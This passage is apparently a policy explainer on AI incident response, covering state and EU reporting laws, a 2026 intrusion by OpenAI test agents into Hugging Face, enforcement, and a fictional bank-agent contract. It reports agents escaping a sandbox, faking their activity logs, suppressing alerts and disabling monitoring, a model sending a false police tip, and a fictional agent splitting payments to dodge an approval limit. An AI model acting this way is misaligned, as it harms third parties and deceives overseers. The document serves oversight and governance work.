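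Defensive reporting is harder to prevent. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In Illinois, companies report directly to the attorney general, who also enforces the law, so they have good reason to let their lawyers remove everything the law doesn't require.

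Legal protection for candour is a better remedy than a longer deadline, which would only give the lawyers more time. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the EU's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. GovAI recommends going further and piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would shield companies from some consequences if they report early and honestly. The states would have to design these carefully, or a company could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for serious negligence.

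The best arrangement is probably the EU code's, which separates a quick first report from a detailed final one. A contract can do the same by requiring a few facts within hours, regular updates, and an explanation once the engineers have one.

### Why California's law did not cover the July intrusion

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

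The intrusion clearly falls outside three of the four categories. Although it was a cyberattack that no human directed, nobody was reported killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category is less clear. A model that deceives its developer can create a reportable incident without hurting anyone. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in saying that the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local adds that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, a finding that METR published more than two weeks after Snow testified.

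Whether the intrusion was reportable therefore probably depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no way to measure that, and a company deciding whether to report itself has an incentive to conclude that the deception showed no such increase.

New York and Illinois shortened the deadline to 72 hours but copied these definitions, so their laws probably would not have required a company to report the intrusion either.

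Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But its annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the intrusion, themselves. OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

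### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the intrusion. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether it had to.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, argues instead that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, that this incident was reportable, but they warn that future ones may not be.

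The Alliance's point is a good answer for July, but only because OpenAI happened to be testing more than the main model, which was unreleased. If it had tested only that model that week, the harm to Hugging Face could have been identical, yet the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker. It would be more sensible to base the duty on where the harm occurs than on when the model is released, because an exemption for laboratory work makes little sense once a model has broken into somebody else's servers.

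OpenAI seems to have treated the duty narrowly in other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. The company also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

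The AI Office may eventually clarify this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first investigation of this kind, into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising that report, states that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. A company deciding today whether to report an incident would still be safer reporting it.

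### Gaps that a shorter deadline would not close

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. One would require companies to report near misses, another would cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and a third would make AI agents easier to trace to their owners. Easier tracing would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom.

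Besides the safe harbour, GovAI recommends three measures for after a report: rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, and follow-up to check that companies have fixed the failures and shared the lessons. OpenAI reported under the EU rules, which do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing with other developers. It could therefore notify the authorities and still decide how much METR would examine.

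Widening the definition should come first, because the other reforms can't help with incidents that no authority hears about. A wider definition would also increase the number of reports, and an agency with a small staff could miss the important ones, as a company can when it has too many alerts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. A sensible rule would keep the 72-hour deadline for actual breaches of control and let companies report near misses in monthly batches.

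### The White House demand

In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers "immediately" disclose incidents, a demand broader than any of the state laws. According to Hoefer, the force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), as well as models that misbehave on their own.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found in September that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test. A White House statement doesn't create such a duty without a law behind it, and the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the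 same month are voluntary.

A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models within hours, so it can put pressure on a company that does not report. Since "immediately" sets no specific deadline, a company should set its own, such as 24 hours from the first alert, and name the official it will contact.

All three states can accept federal reporting standards in place of their own if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits. Until a state formally designates a federal standard, reporting to the federal government doesn't satisfy that state's deadlines.

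### Telling the people affected

The three state laws require developers to report incidents to public authorities, but none requires them to warn the victim. If the intrusion at Hugging Face had met every threshold, OpenAI could have reported it on time to California, New York and Illinois without telling Hugging Face.

Data-breach laws fill only part of this gap. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella explain. But that duty generally falls on the company whose data was exposed. When an AI agent breaks into another firm, that firm may have to notify its customers, but the agent's developer has no matching duty to notify the firm, even though the developer may know far more about the attack.

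In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does include working with affected parties among its ten practices, but the criticism is fair about enforcement, because a victim can't insist on a voluntary practice and usually has no contract with the developer.

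Even a strict duty to warn would achieve little when a developer detects an incident late. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of detection would have brought the warning forward by days at most, but checking every message that left the test would have brought it forward by weeks.

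After detection, though, victims can often limit the harm themselves by replacing stolen passwords, blocking an address or ignoring a false tip, but only if they know about the incident. A developer should therefore promise in a public policy to warn anyone its systems have probably harmed within a few hours of reasonably believing that they did. It should warn them before it writes to regulators, unless a life is in danger. If it waits until it is certain, victims will usually learn about stolen passwords days after they could have changed them. The warning should state when the agent acted, which accounts or addresses it used, what it may have taken and whom to call.

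## Measuring compliance and enforcing it

A supplier that promises a decision within ten minutes usually also records how long its decisions take. If it owes the retailer money for late decisions, those records are the main evidence against it. The retailer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty, and a penalty larger than the cost of keeping the promise.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

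On the night the deputy stopped the refund agent, the monitoring software sent its page at 02:10, the paging service logged the acknowledgement at 02:14, and the payment service withdrew the agent's access at 02:17. If outside companies run the paging and payment services, the supplier can't alter the last two times.

The supplier can also make its own log hard to alter unnoticed. Each new entry can include a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents of the previous entry. If someone later changes 02:21 to 02:19, the altered entry no longer matches the code stored in the next one. The supplier could still recompute every code that follows, so its software should send the latest code to the retailer every few minutes.

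A hash can't reveal an event that nobody logged or correct a bad clock. If an accurate clock records the page and a clock that is three minutes slow records the decision, a 12-minute response appears to take nine. The agreement should specify that all systems use the same time source.

Without such records, people argue about the basic facts. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI instead credits an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July. The outside investigators can't settle this because, according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew and when.

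The state has also struggled to get a full list of incidents. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

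The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders can't work out what share of those incidents the company handled on time unless they see all of them. A company that chose which incidents to disclose could leave out the ones it handled late and appear to have met every deadline.

The agents are also a threat to the record. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is another reason to store logs where agents can't reach them.

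### How many drills prove a promise

Real incidents are too rare to show whether a team reliably meets its response-time limit, so the retailer can run drills, setting off the trigger without warning and timing the response. A team that meets the limit 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 drills in a row, and a worse team has a smaller chance. If a team passes all 59, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident that it meets the limit at least 95% of the time. If the team misses once, the same confidence requires 93 drills in total.

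| Share of responses within the limit | Drills needed with no miss | Drills needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Most companies run far fewer drills. If a team completes four drills in a year without a miss, the company can conclude with the same confidence only that the team meets its limit at least 47% of the time. With twelve drills, that minimum rises to 78%.

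The parties should fix the number of drills in advance. If a team that misses once in 59 drills can extend the test to 93, a team with a true success rate of 95% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The 59-drill test is also harsh on good teams. A team that meets the limit 98% of the time would pass it only 30% of the time, so a contract that fined suppliers for failing would usually fine even a good one. It's fairer to reserve the penalty for results that a good team would rarely produce. With 24 drills a year, a penalty that starts at the fourth miss would apply to a team with a true rate of 95% in about 3% of years, and to a team with a true rate of 75% in about 88% of years.

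### Why drills can mislead

All these figures assume that drills resemble real incidents. A 40-hour working week is only 24% of the whole week, so drills held only in office hours reveal little about responses during the rest of it. Software should schedule drills at random times, including nights and holidays. If one unusually alert manager answers 40 of the 59 pages, the result mainly measures that manager's performance.

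A drill that begins with a page also leaves out detection, which took 55 of the 62 minutes on the night of the faulty refunds. The retailer can test both by planting a fault, such as a batch of refunds that go to its own bank account. Drill scenarios also tend to be clear-cut. In June, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a test because of some odd network scanning, which is much harder than recognising a rehearsed emergency. Some drills should be ambiguous, and some should be false alarms where the right decision is to leave the system running.

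In June 2024 CISA ran its first exercise on AI incidents, a four-hour discussion of a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that participants looked for ways to share information and assessed their response procedures. CISA used the lessons for a playbook on working together, which it published in January 2025.

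That kind of exercise can reveal that nobody has the right phone number, but not how quickly anyone would answer at night. CISA's scenario also concerned threats to the security of AI systems and the systems connected to them. A company whose own agent attacks an outside party faces different decisions, such as whom to warn and whether to stop a profitable test, and should rehearse those separately.

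### Consequences inside a company

| Consequence | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension of the project | Nobody has to confront the project's manager | Staff may avoid recording a miss |
| Freeze on new releases | Executives notice, because they have launch dates | It also punishes teams that did nothing wrong |
| Report to the board | It is cheap and hard to refuse | Directors may read it and do nothing |
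| Lower pay or bonus | The person responsible feels it directly | It gives that person a reason to alter the record |

A heavy consequence can lead people to distort the evidence that would trigger it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the policy's commitment to pause created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A duty manager who could halt a colleague's project by admitting to a missed page would face similar pressure, with less scrutiny.

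A company can reduce the pressure by starting with mild consequences. The first missed limit could go to the board with an explanation. A second miss within six months could automatically suspend the system's permission to run unattended at night until the team passes a set of drills. That suspension is easier to defend than a general freeze because it removes the risk that the misses revealed. Bonuses can depend on drill results and complete records, but they shouldn't depend on low incident counts, because the easiest way to lower the count is to record fewer incidents.

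### Remedies in a contract

Service credits, which are refunds of part of the fee, are the usual remedy when a supplier misses a service level. If the retailer pays £8,000 a month for the refund agent and gets 10% back after a missed response, it receives £800, as much as the faulty agent loses in nine minutes. A supplier that missed one response every quarter would pay £3,200 a year. Proper night cover probably costs much more, so credits this small would let the supplier save money by breaking its promise.

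Damages can follow the loss more closely. If the supplier must pay for every faulty refund issued after the ten-minute limit, and nobody stops the agent until 08:10, it owes £31,500. The retailer shouldn't set a much larger sum to frighten the supplier, because English courts won't enforce a fixed payment that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Writing the estimate of £90 a minute into the contract helps show that the sum is reasonable.

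Two common clauses can cancel this protection. One makes service credits the customer's only remedy. The other caps the supplier's total liability, often at a year's fees, which here would be £96,000 and would cover about three such nights. The contract should exempt missed responses from the first clause and set a separate, higher cap for them.

An audit right lets the retailer inspect the logs and run its own drills. It provides no compensation, but without it the retailer may never learn that it has a claim. Termination is the strongest threat against a supplier that keeps missing its limit, as long as the retailer has another way to answer complaints. The contract should state how many misses allow the retailer to terminate, such as two in six months, so that the retailer doesn't have to prove in court that the failures were serious enough.

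### What AI providers promise their customers

In their standard 2025 service-level agreements for AI models on their clouds, Amazon, Google and Microsoft promised availability, with credits for customers if they fell short. Broadly, a request counted as a failure if the server returned an error or could not be reached. When the refund agent approves a fraudulent claim, the model has answered normally, so the request counts towards the provider's uptime. The provider could therefore meet its guarantee in full while the retailer was having a serious incident.

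OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms of that year disclaimed most warranties about what their models produce. Their promises to defend customers against legal claims mainly covered intellectual property, such as copyright. Providers revise these terms often and negotiate with large customers, so a drafter should check whether the current version sets a response time for cases where a working model does harm. If it doesn't, the supplier of the refund agent shouldn't promise the retailer a fix that only the model's developer can make.

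OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no response times of its own. In it, OpenAI promises only to handle possible incidents "as appropriate" under its separate response plan and to meet legal reporting deadlines.

### When the law enforces a company's own promise

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, report an incident or publish a required document, or that makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, so a customer harmed by a broken promise has to rely on its contract or on other laws.

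Enforcement therefore depends partly on which document contains the commitment. If OpenAI put its 30-minute target for severe alerts into the framework as a firm commitment, missing it could cost the company $1 million. OpenAI announced the target elsewhere, so this penalty probably doesn't apply. The attorney general could argue that because the framework refers to the separate response plan, ignoring the plan also breaks the framework, but OpenAI could cite the words "as appropriate" in its defence.

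| Place | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| EU, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office |

The New York figures are the ones Governor Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act. Both states first proposed higher maximum fines. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that California's original draft set a maximum of $10 million, and that the New York bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences before it was signed. In the EU, a company can be fined for breaking the AI Act itself. A company that signs the code of practice and then ignores its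 own framework loses its main way of showing that it complied with the Act.

Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, a company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas 3% of turnover would be $600 million. A finding that a developer broke its own safety promises could still hurt it more than the fine, for example by strengthening lawsuits from customers and investors.

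### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has made the main public allegations under SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first, from February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this independence.

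The second dispute concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the models it released in June, July and September. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It has some room under the framework, where it promises to estimate risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But loss of control had just occurred at Hugging Face, so it is hard to see why a rating for that risk would have been inappropriate.

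California hasn't publicly tested either allegation in court. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The title page of the November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

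A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, has also demanded transparency about the intrusion, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents that companies report, and the attorney general must also report every year, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The totals should make it easier to see whether companies report any incidents.

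### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

Fining companies for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, gives Anthropic as the main example. Anthropic could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained detailed commitments, to comply with SB 53. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

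Anthropic gives an innocent explanation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it writes that it wants to keep that document focused on the most serious risks and deal with differing regulatory requirements elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, but either way the state can fine the company only for breaking the less detailed document.

However, voluntary promises have also failed. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and it argued that the rule didn't apply to coding. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, which carried no SB 53 penalty. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that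 other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The objection is therefore largely right about how companies write, but it is a weak reason to remove the penalties. Customers can place little reliance on a precise promise that a company can drop without consequence. It would be better for the law to require every framework to state a trigger, a person who may stop the system, a time limit and what happens by default if nobody responds, and to let each company choose the figures. A company could still choose a generous limit of 12 hours, but customers could compare it with a competitor's 30 minutes.

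Someone also has to check that companies comply. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. Gallagher warns that auditing against standards that lack substance would achieve little, and points to financial accounting, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator, not the companies, writes the rules that companies must follow.

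### How people game response times

People who are judged by a time limit can improve their figures without responding faster. English hospitals did this in the early 2000s, when the government wanted them to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The four hours began when a patient came through the door, so hospitals could delay the start. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target.

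AI companies have at least three similar options. The first is to rate incidents too low. If the ten-minute limit covers only high-severity incidents, a supplier that responds late can rate the incident "medium". The written trigger should set the minimum rating automatically, and someone from outside the team should re-rate a random sample of lower-rated incidents. If 10% of a large pool of these incidents are underrated, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The contract can treat each underrated incident found as a missed limit.

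A team can also close incidents early. The supplier might undo a change, mark the fault as repaired and open a new incident when the fault returns the next night, so that one failed repair is recorded as two quick ones. The agreement should let the retailer confirm each closure. If a fault recurs within six months with the same apparent cause, the original incident should be reopened with its original start time.

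Not looking for incidents is the most dangerous option. For example, two suppliers have agents that lose £90 a minute, and both must contain the harm within ten minutes of the first alert.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| First faulty refund to first alert | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| First alert to containment | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Ten-minute limit | Missed | Met |
| Loss | £1,530 | £16,920 |

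Supplier B meets the limit and loses 11 times as much. It could make its record look even better by switching off more of its monitoring. This kind of clock would also have shown nothing wrong at OpenAI between 8 and 19 July, because no alert had started it.

The contract should therefore have a second time limit that runs from the first harmful act, which investigators can usually date from payment records. Planted faults can test detection between real incidents. The supplier should also pay less, for example half the usual damages, when it finds a fault before the retailer does. Otherwise, a supplier that searches its old logs will mostly add to the damages it owes.

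### The dispute over voluntary and binding rules

Almost everyone in this debate wants companies to have response plans. The disagreement is about who should write the rules and whether breaking them should carry a legal penalty.

The case for leaving companies free is that they understand their systems best and the technology changes faster than legislation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because policymakers can't yet define the best ones. Federal policy has also leaned this way. The legislative recommendations the White House released in March 2026 would override state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks, according to Gallagher.

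Voluntary practice has produced some results. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* recorded that OpenAI already had formal response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call rotations, but found no incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's August report on the intrusion also gave far more detail than SB 53 required. But OpenAI had these thresholds and rotations before May 2026, and the news of agents online still didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

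Supporters of binding duties make two main arguments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that the bill turns existing commitments into law so that every company faces the same rules, according to a press release from the California State Senate. A company that stops its agents for a week falls behind competitors that keep theirs running, and a shared duty reduces that disadvantage. GovAI cites evidence from 2026 that the public learned about recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents attacked and the developers themselves, even though several places already had reporting laws.

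That last point can support either side. California's law did not require a report on the most important incident of the year, while a voluntary report described it in detail. But because the report was voluntary, OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine, and relying on a company's cooperation is a greater weakness when the company has more to hide.

Many of the companies and researchers involved favour a mix of company discretion and government oversight. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it leaves developers flexible in how they implement their safety measures, and also supported fines for companies that break their published commitments. OpenAI opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues defend a system in which companies design their own practices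 and the government verifies them, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected.

The case for binding rules is stronger for incident response than for AI safety in general. Nobody yet knows the best way to stop a model from deceiving its developer, so a law that prescribed a method might soon be wrong. But we already know that an alert needs a recipient, a deadline and a record, and those requirements will probably outlast the next several models. Legislators can make them compulsory and leave the methods of detection and repair to the companies.

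The figures will need more frequent revision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can amend its law fairly easily, but that Congress can take years even when people agree on a change. The group wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. The same agency could shorten a response limit when AI agents become faster.

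## A worked agreement, followed through one incident

Northmere Bank, its AI supplier Ostrel, and all the figures in their agreement are fictional. Northmere is a mid-sized Irish bank whose business customers can let Ostrel's agent pay their invoices. The agent may send payments of up to €250 on its own and needs the customer's approval for anything larger.

Agents that move money are already in use. In May Robinhood (2026), a US broker, opened trading accounts and credit cards to its customers' AI agents. Each agent gets a separate account or card, and the customer bears all the risk of its trades. The customer can disconnect the agent at any time, but Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that big US banks have found agents they never vetted inside customers' accounts,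 often because customers shared their passwords. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions.

Northmere doesn't want its customers to carry that risk, so it needs firm promises from Ostrel. EU law already requires some of them. Under Article 30 of DORA, contracts must cover service levels and help with incidents, with that help either free or at a price fixed in advance (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*). Contracts for services that support critical functions must also include precise performance targets (copy from the law firm Hannes Snellman). The parties have to choose these targets themselves, without a standard template. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) calls defining SLAs for AI agents an open challenge.

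### The four severity levels

The agreement defines an "unmatched payment" as one whose amount doesn't equal any invoice the customer has uploaded. Instalments normally produce €2,000 to €5,000 in unmatched payments each weekday and almost none at weekends. All time limits run from the first alert.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent uses access nobody gave it, or unmatched payments pass €20,000 in 24 hours | One payment above €250 leaves without the customer's approval | Customers dispute three payments within seven days | Only one control stops a wrong payment |
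| Recipient | Ostrel's duty manager | Ostrel's duty manager | Ostrel's head of engineering | Ostrel's head of engineering |
| Acknowledgement | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 working day | 2 working days |
| Containment | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 working days | 5 working days |
| Default on silence | Software withdraws payment access after 10 minutes | The same, after 45 minutes | Every payment needs approval after 2 working days | The same, after 5 working days |
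| Who may stop | Duty manager, deputy or Northmere's fraud desk, each alone | The same | The same, or the head of engineering | The same as for Medium |
| Who may restart | Ostrel's safety officer and Northmere's head of payments, together | The same | The same | The same |
| Who is notified | Northmere's fraud desk, within 15 minutes | Fraud desk, within 1 hour | Head of payments, within 1 working day | Head of payments, in a monthly list |
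| Consequence of a miss | Ostrel pays for every unmatched payment from the missed limit until containment; two misses in six months let Northmere terminate | Ostrel pays for every unapproved payment over the same period | Northmere gets back 10% of the month's fee | Ostrel explains the miss to both boards |

The €250 approval limit follows advice from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The Low level reflects the FSB's June draft, which advised firms to reassess their controls after relevant near misses. The draft also called for compensating controls where a bank can't easily return a supplier's system to an earlier version. Northmere can't do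 that with Ostrel's model, so it runs the payment service and can cut off the agent there.

The agreement contains three hard prohibitions:

> 1. The Provider shall ensure that the Agent cannot change its own payment limits, approve its own payments or delay a stop.
> 2. Neither party shall delete or alter any record of an open incident.
> 3. Neither party shall restore the Agent's access to payments until both restart approvers have recorded their approval and their reasons.
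>
> No director, officer or employee of either party may waive these clauses while an incident is open.

### Where the 15 minutes comes from

Northmere decided it could tolerate losing €60,000 in one incident. It started from DORA, under which a cost above €100,000 counts towards classifying an incident as "major". The European Commission's regulation includes overtime, legal advice and compensation in that cost, and doesn't subtract money the bank gets back. Northmere therefore left €40,000 of the €100,000 for those expenses.

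The payment service lets the agent send at most eight payments a minute without approval.

- Highest rate: 8 × €250 = €2,000 a minute
- Longest acceptable delay: €60,000 ÷ €2,000 = 30 minutes from the first wrong payment
- Time before the €20,000 trigger fires at that rate: 10 minutes
- Time left: 20 minutes

The parties kept five minutes in reserve in case the monitoring lagged, which left a containment limit of 15 minutes. The automatic stop comes after ten minutes because queued payments can take up to five more minutes to clear. They chose five minutes for acknowledgement, which Google's *Being On-Call* gives as a typical response time for highly time-critical services.

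### Saturday night

Late one Saturday, the agent had a queue of overdue invoices, most for about €1,000. It had asked the customers for approval, but few of them were checking their messages. At 23:06 it began paying each invoice in instalments of €200, which needed no approval. It sent three instalments, or €600, every minute.

| Time | Event | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 23:06 | The agent starts splitting invoices | €0 |
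| 23:40 | The monitoring software finds that unmatched payments have passed €20,000. It pages Ostrel's duty manager and starts the ten-minute timer. | €20,400 |
| 23:43 | The duty manager hasn't answered, so the software pages the deputy | €22,200 |
| 23:45 | The acknowledgement limit passes | €23,400 |
| 23:48 | The deputy acknowledges and starts reading the payment records | €25,200 |
| 23:50 | Nobody has recorded a decision. The software withdraws the agent's access to payments and alerts Northmere's fraud desk. | €26,400 |
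| 23:52 | The last queued payments leave | €27,600 |

When the stop took effect, the deputy was still checking whether customers had agreed to the instalments. The check was reasonable, but without the stop, the agent could have paid out another €292,800 by 08:00 at the same rate.

### The argument over restarting

At 10:00 on Sunday, Ostrel's engineers reported that an update they made on Wednesday was the cause and that they had undone it. Northmere's head of payments immediately approved a restart because 4,000 invoices were due on Monday. Ostrel's safety officer refused. The head of payments then went to Northmere's chief executive, who agreed that the agent should be running again but had no power to waive the third prohibition.

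The safety officer had checked the payment records instead of relying on the engineers' summary. The records showed that the agent had first split invoices on Monday of the previous week, nine days before the update, so undoing the update could not have removed the cause. That day, Northmere's own staff had told the agent to clear overdue invoices before midnight. The FSB's final guidance warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", and this one had split invoices to meet its deadline without waiting for approval.

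At 16:00 the two approvers agreed on a partial restart in which the agent could prepare payments but customers had to approve every one. If they had continued to disagree, the agent would have stayed off, because under the agreement, nobody else can approve a restart. Some customers were slow to approve payments on Monday, and Northmere paid €7,000 in late fees on their behalf. A repeat of Saturday night would have cost about €27,600, even with the automatic stop working. The approvers allowed a full restart on Tuesday, after Northmere had withdrawn the instruction and the agent had handled a copy of Saturday's queue without splitting any invoices.

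### The missed deadline

The duty manager had left their phone on silent, and the deputy acknowledged the alert after eight minutes. Ostrel argued that it owed nothing because the payments had stopped within the 15-minute containment limit. But the agreement sets a separate five-minute limit for acknowledgement, and the outside paging company had recorded the acknowledgement at 23:48. Ostrel therefore paid for the unmatched payments from 23:45 to 23:52, which came to €4,200.

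Ostrel is more worried about losing the contract, because another miss at the Critical level within six months would let Northmere end it. Ostrel now tests both phones at the start of every shift.

### What worked and what didn't

The Critical trigger caught about 100 payments that were too small to matter individually. The automatic stop worked even though the person on duty didn't answer, and the restart rule prevented a second night of losses after the engineers blamed the wrong cause.

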